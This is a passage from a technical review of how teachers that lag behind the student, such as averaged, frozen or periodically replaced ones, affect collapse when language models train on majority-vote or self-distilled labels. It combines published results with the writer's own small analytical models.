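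*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) provides the most relevant warning for majority voting. Self-distillation made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B more confident, and it expressed less doubt while reasoning. When the teacher was updated at a rate of 0.05, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell further than with a fixed teacher. The proposed explanation is a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, whose targets make the student more confident again. Majority voting also pushes the student toward greater confidence because it rewards agreement, but there is no correct solution in the teacher's prompt to limit the effect.

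*Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favor of a teacher that doesn't lag behind the student. The teacher is the current student with the correct solution in its prompt, and this beat frozen, averaged and periodically replaced teachers. In a second component, the student rewrites its own responses and trains on the rewrites that are shorter and reach the correct answer. With both components, Qwen3-8B averaged 65.97% on four sets of competition problems, 35.62 points more than with standard self-distillation from a frozen teacher. Part of that gap comes from the position of the solution in the prompt, which also differs between the two methods.

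The researchers traced the frozen teacher's weakness to the way it discouraged the student from checking its work. When a student's response had reached a wrong answer, the frozen teacher gave a 94.5% probability to stopping there, even though its prompt contained the correct solution. Where the student reconsidered with words like "Wait", it gave those words a probability of only 22.0%. As the updated teacher changed, its probability of stopping at a wrong answer fell from 90.4% to 41.3%, and its probability for words of reconsideration rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

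This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' result, in which the same base model failed within 20 steps when the teacher had no lag. Responses got longer in both studies. In Yin and colleagues' study, the extra length was mostly useful checking, and the model may have been recovering an ability it already had, since Qwen3-8B has a long-reasoning mode that they had switched off. The correct solution in their teacher's prompt probably helped too, whereas Guo and colleagues' teacher was given at best another response that had reached the right answer.

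### How far this applies to voted labels

By July 2026, three of the groups above had compared several averaging rates for a language-model teacher, so the review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (August 2026) goes too far when it states that nobody had yet calibrated this rate. It correctly states that no one has systematically compared the main update rules while giving every teacher the same extra information. There is even less evidence for majority voting, where the teacher gets no extra information.

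Not having the solution should make both extremes worse for a teacher that votes. A frozen teacher that can read the solution may still give good targets late in training, but a frozen teacher that votes can never label a question correctly if its usual answer is wrong. A current copy with the solution in its prompt has a check on the student's errors. A current copy that votes has no such check, and the results of online voting show the effect. An intermediate optimum is therefore more plausible for voted labels than for self-distillation, and the results for the three teachers that Zhang and colleagues compared are consistent with one.

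The best update rate for self-distillation probably does not transfer to a voting teacher. In self-distillation, every small change in the teacher alters thousands of token targets. Small changes don't affect the result of a vote as long as the same answer still gets the most votes, so a voting teacher might work with faster updates than these experiments suggest. But when the vote switches to a wrong answer, every rollout with the right answer loses its reward at once.

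The comparison also depends on learning rates. Under AdamW, multiplying the teacher's average lag in steps by the learning rate gives a rough upper limit on how far a weight can have moved in that time. For Guo and colleagues' moving average, with an update rate of 0.04, the limit is 24 × 0.00001, or 0.00024. For Co-rewarding-II's opening decay of 0.99, an update rate of 0.01, it is 99 × 0.000003, or about 0.0003. The two methods may therefore keep the teacher about equally far behind despite their different update rates. For Zhang and Ba's best anchor, the limit is about 0.001, roughly three times as large.

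A proper test for voted labels would run Co-rewarding-II with several constant decays, say from 0.9 to 0.9999, with several seeds for each and a separate fixed anchor. Training would also have to continue well past 300 steps, because Guo and colleagues' ranking changed between steps 100 and 300.

A design from *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) could help separate the effect of label quality from that of lag. The researchers train a student for 50 updates, freeze it, and restart from the original model, using the frozen student as the teacher for the first 25 updates. This teacher is ahead of the new student but does not change. If a voting teacher built this way did as well as an averaged one, better labels would be enough to explain the gain in Co-rewarding-II, and continuous updating would matter only as a way to get them.

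## Teachers replaced at intervals instead of averaged

Several label-free methods train in rounds instead of keeping a running average. At the start of a round, the current model answers every question several times, and its most frequent answer to each becomes the label. The student trains on those labels, then becomes the teacher that labels the questions for the next round. The labels stay fixed within a round, however the student changes, but they can change abruptly between rounds because the new teacher has everything the student learned in the last round, including its errors.

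This teacher is a periodic copy, like DINO's previous-epoch teacher, which avoided collapse without averaging.

### Labels stored before training

The simplest case has one round and no promotion. The first version of Shafayat and colleagues' paper, from May 2025, describes a variant of SRT that works this way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B voted on the training questions before training began, then trained against the stored answers. Training was stable, and accuracy was comparable to ordinary SRT's. The paper gives learning curves but no final scores, so small differences are hard to judge. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that refreshing the labels during training may bring little benefit and can add instability.

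Zhang and colleagues did find a benefit from refreshing. The starting models may explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a specialised mathematics model, so its first votes were probably already good, whereas the frozen Qwen3-4B-Base teacher labelled only about 25% of questions correctly.

A stored label also differs from the label of a frozen teacher that votes again on every pass. The earlier teacher answers "12" in 62.5% of its rollouts and "15" in the rest, so a vote of eight picks "15" about one time in four. The probability that "15" is the label on all three of three passes is about 1 in 64 if the teacher votes again each time, but about 1 in 4 if the program stores the first vote. A larger vote makes storing "15" less likely, and one stored vote of 32 rollouts requires only as much generated text as four votes of eight.

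### Label accuracy over several rounds in R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained models for several rounds without any supplied questions. Two copies of a base model take different roles. The Challenger writes mathematics questions and the Solver answers them. Each round starts with five training steps for the Challenger. If p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that agree with the most frequent one, the Challenger earns

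1 − 2 · |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for writing similar questions in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions, the Solver answers each one ten times, and a program keeps the questions on which three to seven answers match the majority. Finally, the Solver trains for 15 steps on the stored majority answers. The labels in each round therefore come from the Solver as it was at the end of the round before.

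Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions per round from a run with Qwen3-4B-Base and checked the labels against GPT-4o's answers. In round 1, 79% of the labels matched, falling to 69% in round 2 and 63% in round 3. Both the questions and the Solver that voted on them changed between rounds, so the researchers also tested each Solver on each round's questions.

| Questions | Starting model (%) | Solver after round 1 (%) | Solver after round 2 (%) | Solver after round 3 (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
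|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 52.5 | 53.0 | 51.5 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Round 3 | 44.0 | 47.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 63.0 |

The questions got harder, since every Solver scored lower on round 3's questions than on round 1's. The round 1 Solver dropped from 59.0% to 47.0%. There is little sign that the teacher got worse at answering. The round 2 Solver, which labelled round 3's questions, scored 45.0% on them, compared with 44.0% for the starting model.

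Harder questions may not fully explain the drop in label accuracy, though. The starting model labelled round 1's questions and scored 48.0% on them. The Solver from round 1 labelled round 2's questions and scored 53.0% on them, yet its labels were ten points less accurate. If the scores are for single answers, voting added 31 points in round 1 but only 16 in round 2 and 18 in round 3. A trained Solver may repeat the same mistake more often, so that voting corrects fewer mistakes, or the Challenger may have found questions with a common wrong answer. With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this is only suggestive. Having every Solver vote on the same questions would be more informative.

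The exact accuracy also depends on the judge. With Gemini as the judge, the labels for the same base model were 71.0% correct in round 1 and 48.8% in round 3. Huang and colleagues used Gemini to compare three sizes of Qwen3 base model over four rounds. The scores in the table are averages over mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | 0.6B labels (%) | 0.6B score | 1.7B labels (%) | 1.7B score | 4B labels (%) | 4B score |
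|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 16.77 | – | 32.71 | – | 42.58 |
| 1 | 70.6 | 27.39 | 69.4 | 39.19 | 71.0 | 48.06 |
| 2 | 53.4 | 27.15 | 55.2 | 39.20 | 56.2 | 48.44 |
| 3 | 50.8 | 25.05 | 52.2 | 37.03 | 48.8 | 49.07 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 25.15 | 45.2 | 38.27 | 42.2 | 46.52 |

All three models gained most in round 1 and later lost some of that gain. Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the only cause, because the smallest model peaked when its labels were 70.6% correct and the largest when they were 48.8% correct. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because the smallest model began to decline in round 2, when its labels were only 53.4% correct. The 1.7B model supports their view better, since it improved in the round with its worst labels, though its gain of 1.2 points could be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-generated data also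 reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

This decline began within 60 steps, even though the labels were fixed within each round. SRT, which takes a new vote at every step, did not peak until 400 to 600 steps on DAPO. The main reason for the difference is probably that R-Zero trains the Solver on questions where its votes are split and the labels are least reliable. When Shafayat and colleagues instead kept only the third of DAPO on which the starting model's answers agreed most, SRT ran for three passes without collapsing.

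### Smaller gains with each promotion

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) also trains in rounds, but starts from existing questions. In each round, the current model answers every question eight times. A program pairs a response giving the most common answer with one giving the least common, and training makes the first more likely relative to the second. Each pair's weight is the difference in votes divided by eight, so a 7-to-1 split counts three times as much as a 5-to-3 split. The model also writes new questions, and the program drops any question whose winning answer has too few votes.

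The table gives test accuracy for Llama-3 Base 8B, both for single answers and for a vote among eight answers. It omits the starting model's voting accuracy on GSM8K because the paper gives two different figures for it.

| Model | GSM8K, single (%) | GSM8K, vote (%) | MATH, single (%) | MATH, vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 41.17 | – | 14.46 | 18.20 |
| After round 1 | 61.03 | 71.49 | 17.36 | 25.70 |
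| After round 2 | 63.91 | 71.11 | 19.72 | 24.58 |
| After round 3 | 64.21 | 70.81 | 19.76 | 24.66 |

Single answers kept improving, but the vote stopped improving after round 1. Since the vote supplies the labels, the models promoted after rounds 2 and 3 were no better as teachers than the one promoted after round 1. On GSM8K, the vote's lead over a single answer shrank from 10.5 points to 6.6, which left the student less to learn from it. Round 3 added only 0.30 points on GSM8K and 0.04 on MATH.

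Training did not collapse in any of these three rounds, each of which made ten passes through its data. One likely reason is the filter, which kept only questions on which at least half the votes agreed. Prasad and colleagues raised this threshold in round 2, to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH, because training had made the model more consistent. However, setting the threshold too high can remove too much data. In round 1 on MATH, raising it from 10% to 50% reduced the data from 6,700 pairs to 1,800 and improved accuracy from 15.44% to 17.36%. At 70%, fewer than 700 pairs remained and accuracy fell to 14.76%.

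*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports a similar slowdown on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. The model, Gemma 3 4B, learned from signals it generated itself. Its single-attempt accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, then to 43.3% and 44.1%. The share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%, so training mostly made the model more reliable on puzzles it could already solve.

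### Remembering labels instead of weights

A method can also make the labels change more slowly by storing each question's past labels instead of keeping an old model. Laine and Aila's temporal ensembling (2016) did this with per-image averages. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a language model that judges which of two responses is better. For each pair, the model writes a critique and a verdict y, which is +1 or −1 depending on which response it prefers.

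On visit n to a pair, the model gives eight verdicts. The program averages them and adds the average of all earlier labels for the same pair, starting with the initial model's label ŷ₀:

current = (y₁ + … + y₈) / 8

memory = (ŷ₀ + ŷ₁ + … + ŷₙ₋₁) / n

ŷₙ = sign(current + memory)

The printed formula for the memory divides by n − 1, but it has n terms and the text describes it as an average, so the intended divisor must be n. A rollout gets a reward of +1 if its verdict matches the label and −1 otherwise. If the sum is zero, the label is 0 and the pair gets no reward on that visit. Matching rollouts get a small extra reward if their critiques resemble the others.

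These formulas make the initial label very hard to change. Suppose ŷ₀ is +1. On the first visit, the memory is 1 and the current average is at least −1, so the sum cannot be negative. Even if seven of eight verdicts are −1, the sum is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the label stays +1. Only a unanimous vote of −1 changes the label, to 0. The memory on the next visit is then 0.5, and the label switches to −1 if at least seven of the eight verdicts are −1. Because Liang and colleagues trained for only four passes, most pairs probably kept their initial label.

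Their ablations on Qwen3-8B can therefore be read as comparing fixed and moving labels. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks for judging responses.

| Source of labels | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 70.9 |
| Current vote only | 70.4 |
| Memory only | 72.3 |
| Memory and current vote | 73.5 |

With the memory alone, the formula returns the initial label on every visit, so that setting amounts to training on stored labels. It scored about two points higher than the current vote alone. The full rule added another 1.2 points, although it can differ from the stored labels only on pairs where the student's verdicts at some point all went against the stored label. Leaving out such pairs may help, but Liang and colleagues report one score per setting, so the gain could also be chance.

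A label memory can behave much more like an averaged teacher if it stores vote shares and gradually reduces the weight of old ones, though it does this once per visit instead of once per step. In Zhang and colleagues' runs on DAPO-14k, a pass takes about 110 steps, so a memory would have to keep 33% of its old content at each visit to match a decay of 0.99 per step. In SRT's runs on DAPO, a pass takes about 1,090 steps and the matching share is 0.002%, so the label would in practice come from the current vote alone. With passes that long, any memory strong enough to affect the label would rely on votes more than 1,000 steps old.

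The two kinds of teacher differ even when their rates match. An averaged teacher that has learned a new method can use it on every question, while a label memory changes only for the questions the student revisits. The label memory therefore offers no protection in a single pass over the questions, or in R-Zero, where the questions are new in every round.

A label memory gives less influence to an overconfident student because it pools votes instead of averaging weights. It also needs no second model, only a short list of answers and counts for each question.

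### Cost and sudden changes

Training in rounds can take less computation than keeping an averaged teacher. Co-rewarding-II generates about 307,000 teacher responses in 300 steps. Labeling each of the 14,100 questions in DAPO-14k once, by a vote over eight rollouts, would take about 113,000. The saving disappears if the teacher relabels the questions on every pass, but the teacher still doesn't have to be in memory while the student trains. *RoiRL* uses majority-vote rewards in repeated offline rounds and reports much lower memory and computing needs than TTRL, partly because it also doesn't use a reference model.

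The disadvantage is that many labels can change at once. If the student has started to answer "0" to a fifth of the questions by the end of a round, all of those answers become labels at the next promotion. With an averaged teacher, the same labels would switch over many steps, as "0" overtook the old answer on each question. But because the labels are stored, researchers can compare the old and new answers to every question before the next round begins and see the change before it does harm.

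### Checking a teacher before promotion

The end of a round is a natural point to test the student and decide whether it should become the teacher. Prasad and colleagues measure the student's accuracy after every pass on about 800 training questions with true answers, set aside from each of GSM8K and MATH. The round's most accurate checkpoint then labels the data for the next round. They compare only the new round's checkpoints, and the paper describes no rule for keeping the old teacher if all of these are worse.

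No separate questions were available for such a check on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, so training used the number of passes that had worked best on MATH. Accuracy still rose from 11.6% to 17.0% and then 18.1%, so a check may matter little in the first two rounds. R-Zero promotes its Solver after a fixed 15 steps, and its 4B model's score fell from 49.07 in round 3 to 46.52 in round 4. With a good enough check, R-Zero would have kept the round 3 model.

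Smaller losses in accuracy can be detected with more labelled questions. With 800 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, so a loss of 2.5 points is hard to distinguish from chance. The standard error is nearly four points with 1% of DAPO, the sample that Shafayat and colleagues used to decide when to stop. A collapse would be easy to detect with either set, but a slow decline over several rounds could go unnoticed if each check compared the student only with its immediate predecessor. Comparing it with the best earlier teacher would be safer.

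Some warning signs can be detected without knowing the correct answers. A program could block the promotion of a student that gives the same answer to many unrelated questions, as Ye and colleagues' students did when they collapsed. It could also flag a student whose votes differ from the old teacher's on an unusually large share of questions, though a student that has just improved might be flagged too.

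Researchers could run the same checks on an averaged teacher, but the teacher would keep picking up the student's errors between checks. They would need to save earlier versions of the teacher and restore one when a check failed. With training in rounds, the old teacher is unchanged when the student fails, so the next round can start again from that teacher.

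## Why lag slows self-reinforcement: a small model

An averaged teacher eventually absorbs any error that the student keeps making. A small model with two possible answers shows roughly how long this takes and when the error still fails to take over. This section starts with a single question because the outcome differs when many questions share one network's parameters.

### One question on its own

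He and colleagues proved that majority-vote training drives a student towards certainty if the vote always returns the same answer. Let p be the probability that the student gives the majority answer. Suppose the student could train on that label until it reached the best possible policy, with a KL penalty of weight β on moving away from where it stood at the start of the step. Every response with the majority answer would become e^(1/β) times as likely relative to the rest, so p would rise to

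p* = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

A real training step covers only part of the distance from p to p*. The proof assumes that each step covers at least some fixed positive fraction of it. Under this assumption, p approaches 1, and 1 − p eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step. The theorem gives this factor as e^(−1/β), which holds only if each step covers the full distance, so real training is slower.

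The KL penalty does not stop the process, because the proof measures it from the current student at each step. A penalty towards a fixed model would stop p short of 1, at odds e^(1/β) times the starting odds. In Co-rewarding-II, β is 0.001, so the factor is e^1000 and the difference has no practical importance.

He et al. checked the result on four MATH500 questions, training on each one separately with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answers started with only 7% to 15% of the rollouts. After 50 steps, the same four answers had 98.5% to 99.8%.

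A vote among eight rollouts is much noisier than one among 1,024, so the assumption of a stable majority is less reliable in ordinary training. A second proof, in *PowerFlow* (2026), replaces each answer's sampled reward with its expected value, which is the answer's probability of winning the vote. The most probable answer is the most likely to win and again ends up with all the probability. This result describes training on average, and a single run can differ.

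### A frozen teacher leads to the same answer

Now let a separate teacher cast the votes. The calculation that follows is original and untested. Call the two answers + and −. The student gives + with probability p, and its logit z is the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the student is undecided. The teacher gives + with probability q and has logit s. It casts three votes, and the chance that + wins is

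P₊(s) = q²(3 − 2q)

A rewarded + rollout pushes z up by 1 − p, and a rewarded − rollout pushes it down by p. The average push on z is therefore

p(1 − p)P₊ − (1 − p)p(1 − P₊) = p(1 − p)(2P₊(s) − 1)

Subtracting the mean reward of the other rollouts, as RLOO does, leaves this average unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the average's size but not its sign.

The sign depends only on the teacher. If the teacher prefers +, then P₊ is above one half, and the push towards + continues however confident the student already is. A frozen teacher that gives + in 62.5% of its rollouts labels the question + about 68% of the time, but the student still goes to 100% because the reward always favours the more frequent label.

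An averaged teacher starts with the student's own preference and then follows the student as it moves further in the same direction. The teacher's logit never reaches zero, so the student again ends at the answer it preferred at the start. On a single question, lag therefore does not correct a student whose most common answer is wrong, but it does slow the student down. With the step size used in the next calculation, going from 62.5% to 99% takes about 415 steps if the teacher has no lag and about 1,080 if it is frozen.

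### How much an averaged teacher slows the feedback

The feedback is easiest to measure near indecision, where both logits are close to zero. There p(1 − p) is about 1/4 and 2P₊(s) − 1 is about 3s/4, so the push on the student is proportional to the teacher's logit. Write c for 3/16 of the effective step size, and κ for the teacher's update rate 1 − α. If the logits change in proportion to the weights, then per training step

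ż = cs

ṡ = κ(z − s)

where a dot means the rate of change. The solution contains one growing pattern, in which both logits increase by the same proportion at every step. Its growth rate is

g = (−κ + √(κ² + 4cκ)) / 2

The square root is larger than κ for every κ above zero, so g is always positive, and even a very slow averaged teacher doesn't turn the growth into decay. The table shows how long a small lean towards one answer takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7) when c = 0.05.

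| Teacher | Growth rate per step | Steps to multiply by e |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 0.0500 | 20 |
| α = 0.99 | 0.0179 | 56 |
| α = 0.999 | 0.0066 | 152 |
| α = 0.9999 | 0.0022 | 457 |

The delay grows much more slowly than the lag. For a slow teacher, g is close to √(cκ), so a tenfold cut in the update rate makes the growth only about three times slower. The student keeps moving before the teacher catches up, because even a small teacher logit is enough to shift the votes. At α = 0.9999, the teacher's logit is only 4% of the student's during this growth.

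With a frozen teacher, κ is zero and the student's logit grows linearly instead of exponentially, because the student's own movement no longer adds to the push. If the student starts with the teacher's logit, its logit after t steps is 1 + ct times the starting value, which is double after 20 steps and six times the starting value after 100.

A teacher replaced at intervals falls between the two. If the student is copied into the teacher every T steps, its logit grows by a factor of 1 + cT between copies. With T = 198, which gives the same mean lag as α = 0.99, the logit takes about 83 steps on average to grow by a factor of e, compared with 56 for the averaged teacher. With T = 1,998, which matches the mean lag of α = 0.999, it takes about 433 steps, compared with 152. This gives some support to Guo and colleagues' view that complete freezing matters more than mean lag. They also argue that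 drift builds up in an averaged teacher whatever its update rate, which agrees with the positive g found here, but in this model the periodic copy also has a positive growth rate.

Their remedy is to copy the student only after a minimum wait, and only if the reward has improved since the last copy and no responses have become unusually long. The reward condition would be unreliable under majority voting, where the reward rises as the student collapses.

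### Near ties and luck

When two answers start almost level, sampling noise can decide which one takes over. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates the initial runner-up's chance of winning under ordinary majority voting with single-token answers. It equals the probability that a normally distributed noise term exceeds the initial gap, and the noise grows with the square root of the step size. In a simulated question with ten options and groups of eight, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. In nine runs out of ten, the lead last changed hands long before the question locked in.

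The result is hard to reverse. Hwang and colleagues count a question as decided when one answer reaches 95% probability. In the groups of questions they kept training for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later switched to another answer.

A slow teacher should reduce the part played by luck, because noise enters the student first and affects the labels only through the average. In the two-answer model, lag multiplies the early leader's advantage, measured in standard deviations of the noise, by

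(1 + g/κ) · √(g/c)

If the runner-up would win a race 30% of the time without lag, then for c = 0.05 its chance drops to about 19% at α = 0.99, 7% at 0.999 and 0.6% at 0.9999. These figures assume that the race ends while both answers are still close. Whether the drop helps depends on the question, since the early leader may be wrong.

Hwang and colleagues also found that answers do not move independently in a real network. Training pushes down the trailing answers, and this also lowers whichever leading answer shares more parameters with them. In their experiments on multiple-choice questions with three language models, a formula that ignored this effect fitted the outcomes only when they increased the step size by a factor of 12 to 40. The two-answer model leaves out this effect because it has no trailing answers.

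### Many questions and a shared bias

None of this explains why a student gives the same answer to unrelated questions, which Ye and colleagues traced to an answer score that all questions share. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, uses a similar shared term to explain why small training sets stay stable while large ones collapse. In Ding's model there are N questions with two answers each, and the logit of question i is

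zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The part uᵢ belongs to that question alone. The part v is common to all of them, such as a general preference for one number, and λ is the strength of the coupling. There is no teacher, so the student votes on its own answers. For three rollouts the average push on a single question is

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Each step draws a small batch of questions, so a question's own parameter receives only a 1/N share of the training. The common parameter receives a push from every question:

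żᵢ = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (mean of F over all questions)

where η is the step size. The first term makes the student more confident in its existing answer to each question, which is sharpening. The second moves all the questions in the same direction.

Suppose the logit is 0.5 on half the questions and −0.5 on the other half. The pushes cancel, so v stays at zero. Now add 0.1 to every logit. The first half moves to 0.6, where F is 0.067, and the second half to −0.4, where F is −0.047. The mean push is now positive, so the shift grows. If the logits start at 2 and −2 instead, the same shift gives pushes of 0.076 and −0.084. Their mean is negative, so the shift shrinks. The change from growth to shrinkage happens when the starting logits are ±1.317, at which the student gives its more likely answer 79% of the time.

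The outcome is a race. Sharpening moves every question past 1.317 and so ends the unstable period, but it takes a number of steps proportional to N. The common bias grows at a rate that does not depend on N. A larger training set therefore gives the bias more time, and collapse follows above a critical number of questions:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

Here δ is the size of the small random bias that starts the process, a is the initial logit, and F* = 0.096 is the push at the edge of the unstable range. The logarithm in the denominator is zero for a student that starts at that edge. If the student starts out more confident than that, the model predicts no collapse at any N.

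Ding tested the formula in simulations with real sampling and voting. With λ = 0.1 and a starting logit of 0.5, collapse became more likely than not at 536 questions. In collapsed runs, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance for two answers. Doubling the coupling cut the critical number of questions to just under a quarter of its previous value, while a sixteenfold increase in batch size only roughly doubled it. With GRPO, increasing the group size from three rollouts to 16 raised it from 548 to 1,557. Language-model training normally uses Adam or a close variant, and the critical number was about nine times higher with Adam than with plain gradient descent.

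Sharing can also shorten the unstable period, if training on one question makes the student more confident in its existing answers to the others. When Ding made this second coupling strong enough, no run collapsed, even with 32,768 questions.

### Ding's test on a small Transformer

Ding then tested the theory on a real but very small network. Each input is six digits, and the correct answer is + if the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with true labels, the network trained on the majority vote of three of its own samples.

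One version of the network cannot develop a common bias. It evaluates each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and takes the difference between the two outputs, so anything that raises every output equally cancels. This version did not collapse in any of 168 runs. Ding then gave it an adjustable common bias. With weak coupling, 132 of 168 runs collapsed, and with strong coupling, 335 of 336 did. This is good evidence that the bias causes collapse, because the conditions differed only in the bias.

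The theory was less successful at predicting individual cases. Forecasts based on the coupling before training matched the majority outcome in 71% of conditions, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. One ordinary network started so confident that the theory predicted almost no growth of a common bias, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The couplings can change during training, which explains some of the errors, but not that one. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

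Ding also added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common across each batch, which resembles the centering in DINO. A large enough bonus stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network had learned another balanced rule unrelated to the task. A real network has many shared directions, and if one is removed, the next strongest can still grow. An averaged teacher lags in all of them, so it should slow growth in each.

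### A lagged teacher in Ding's model

To add a teacher, let w be the student's common bias and x the teacher's. Half the questions still lean each way, and the student gives its favourite answer with probability p. For small biases the averages work out to

ẇ = −Aw + Bx

ẋ = κ(w − x)

with

A = ηλ² · p(1 − p) · (2p − 1) · (2P₊ − 1)

B = ηλ² · p(1 − p) · (slope of 2P₊ − 1)

where P₊ and its slope refer to the teacher on a question where it leans towards +.

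A is the student's resistance. When the student shifts towards +, it becomes more certain on the questions that already leaned that way, and their push weakens. It becomes less certain on the others, and their push towards − grows stronger. B is the teacher's pull, which comes from close votes that the teacher's bias tips towards +. The bias grows at the rate

g = (−(A + κ) + √((A + κ)² + 4κ(B − A))) / 2

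This is positive exactly when B is greater than A, for any κ above zero. If the teacher and student are equally confident, B is greater than A up to a logit of 1.187, or a probability of 77% for the favourite answer. That matches Ding's figure for a student voting among five of its own rollouts, because three separate votes happen to produce the same average push. The same condition applies to a teacher copied periodically, at any interval. So for given levels of confidence, lag determines how fast a common bias grows but not whether it grows.

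A frozen teacher (κ = 0) is the exception, since x cannot change and the student's bias settles at a level proportional to x. If the teacher has no common bias, any the student picks up by chance dies away.

One experiment by He and colleagues seems to contradict this. They sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the labels by the initial vote, and made 1,024 updates, each on one question. The voting reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on three competition sets fell to zero. This probably happened because they fixed the rollouts as well as the labels. The resistance A exists only while the program scores the student's current answers. If the student starts to answer "0" but all the rollouts come from the original model, nothing penalises the new habit. SRT with labels from a fixed checkpoint kept drawing new rollouts, and it stayed stable.

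The choice of KL anchor also affects the condition. A penalty towards a fixed model without the bias adds some amount k to A, so the bias grows only if B exceeds A + k. If the teacher is also the anchor, as in Co-rewarding-II, the penalty pulls the student towards x instead of zero. This adds k to both A and B, so the condition doesn't change. With β at 0.001, the difference between the two anchors is probably small.

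### When a delay is enough to prevent collapse

The growth condition can hold for thousands of steps without a collapse, because the bias also takes time to become large. In Ding's standard setting (λ = 0.1, η = 4, starting logit 0.5) with 800 training questions, the unstable period lasts about 1,200 steps without lag. The table shows how a small bias that the teacher and student share at the start changes over time. Its values are approximate solutions of the equations for the average push.

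| Teacher | Steps to multiply by e at first | Student's largest bias, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| No lag | 185 | 30 times |
| α = 0.99 | 270 | 17 times |
| α = 0.999 | 630 | 7 times |
| α = 0.9999 | 2,500 | 4 times |
| Frozen | no feedback | 4 times |

Without lag, a starting bias of 0.05 would grow to 1.5, enough to reverse the answers it disfavors. At α = 0.999, it would peak at about 0.37 and then shrink, and every question would keep its initial answer. Even with a frozen teacher, the student's bias reaches four times its starting value, because the labels already contain some bias and the reward amplifies it.

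A slow teacher makes the unstable period longer. Its confidence trails the student's, and as long as it gives its most frequent answer less than about 69% of the time, B stays above A however confident the student is. Lag still helps overall in this example, because A and B both contain the factor p(1 − p), which falls towards zero as the student becomes confident. By the time a slow teacher has picked up much of the bias, the student hardly responds to it.

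The protection depends on how the lag compares with the time the questions need to settle. At α = 0.99 the mean lag is 99 steps, a small part of the 1,200-step unstable period, and the protection is modest. At α = 0.999 the lag is about as long as that period. With 8,000 questions, however, the period would last about 12,000 steps, and even a bias that at first grows by a factor of e only every 630 steps would have ample time to take over. A given decay can therefore raise the critical number of questions, but it cannot make every data set safe.

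The step counts above do not carry over to a language model. Nobody has measured λ or c for one, and Ding's simulations used plain gradient descent. In the equations, an answer is a single choice between two options, half the questions lean toward each option, and averaging weights is assumed to average logits too. The equations include the average push but leave out the random bias that each batch adds. The dependence of growth on whether B exceeds A is the result most likely to hold if these details change, because it requires only a teacher that follows the student and a bias that is still small.

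### Wrong majorities that lag leaves in place

Even if a slow teacher prevents a common bias, the model's answer to each question still moves towards the majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why the majority answer can be wrong. The model's most probable answer may be wrong, which is a systematic error, or it may be right but the sampled rollouts happen to favour another answer.

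For two possible answers, let γ be the distance between one half and the model's probability of being correct. With m rollouts, the chance that the vote misses the more probable answer is at most

exp(−2mγ²)

The bound falls quickly as m grows, but it overestimates the true probability. In the earlier example of a 62.5% preference, γ is 0.125 and the bound for 32 rollouts is 37%, while the true probability is about 8%. If the preferred answer is wrong, that 8% is the chance of a correct label, so more votes make a wrong label more likely.

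Systematic error dominated in a run by Wang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 questions of AIME25, where its accuracy before training was 0.8%. Almost all the voted labels were wrong from the start. During training, the share of rollouts that agreed with them rose towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero. A common bias isn't needed to explain this, because accuracy would also be zero if the model had settled on a separate wrong answer for each question. By the argument for a single question, a lagged or frozen teacher would have led to the same result.

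A wrong majority can change only through what the model learns on other questions, but this does happen. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on MATH500, it correctly answered nearly all the questions that its initial majority vote had got right, and some that the vote had got wrong. In a study by He and colleagues, a model was trained separately on six questions, using a reward for confidence that mostly favoured wrong answers, and went from wrong to right on both of the other questions used to test it.

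Shared parameters therefore spread useful corrections as well as a common bias. With a frozen teacher, neither affects the labels. With an averaged teacher, a correction improves the labels only if it reaches the teacher before the student puts nearly all its probability on the wrong answer.

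## What longer training runs show about delay and prevention

In the runs published so far, students with a slowly updated teacher go longer without collapsing than students that train on their own votes. But the longest Co-rewarding-II runs end after about 330 steps, which may be too short to distinguish a teacher that prevents collapse from one that only delays it.

### Stability of Co-rewarding-II

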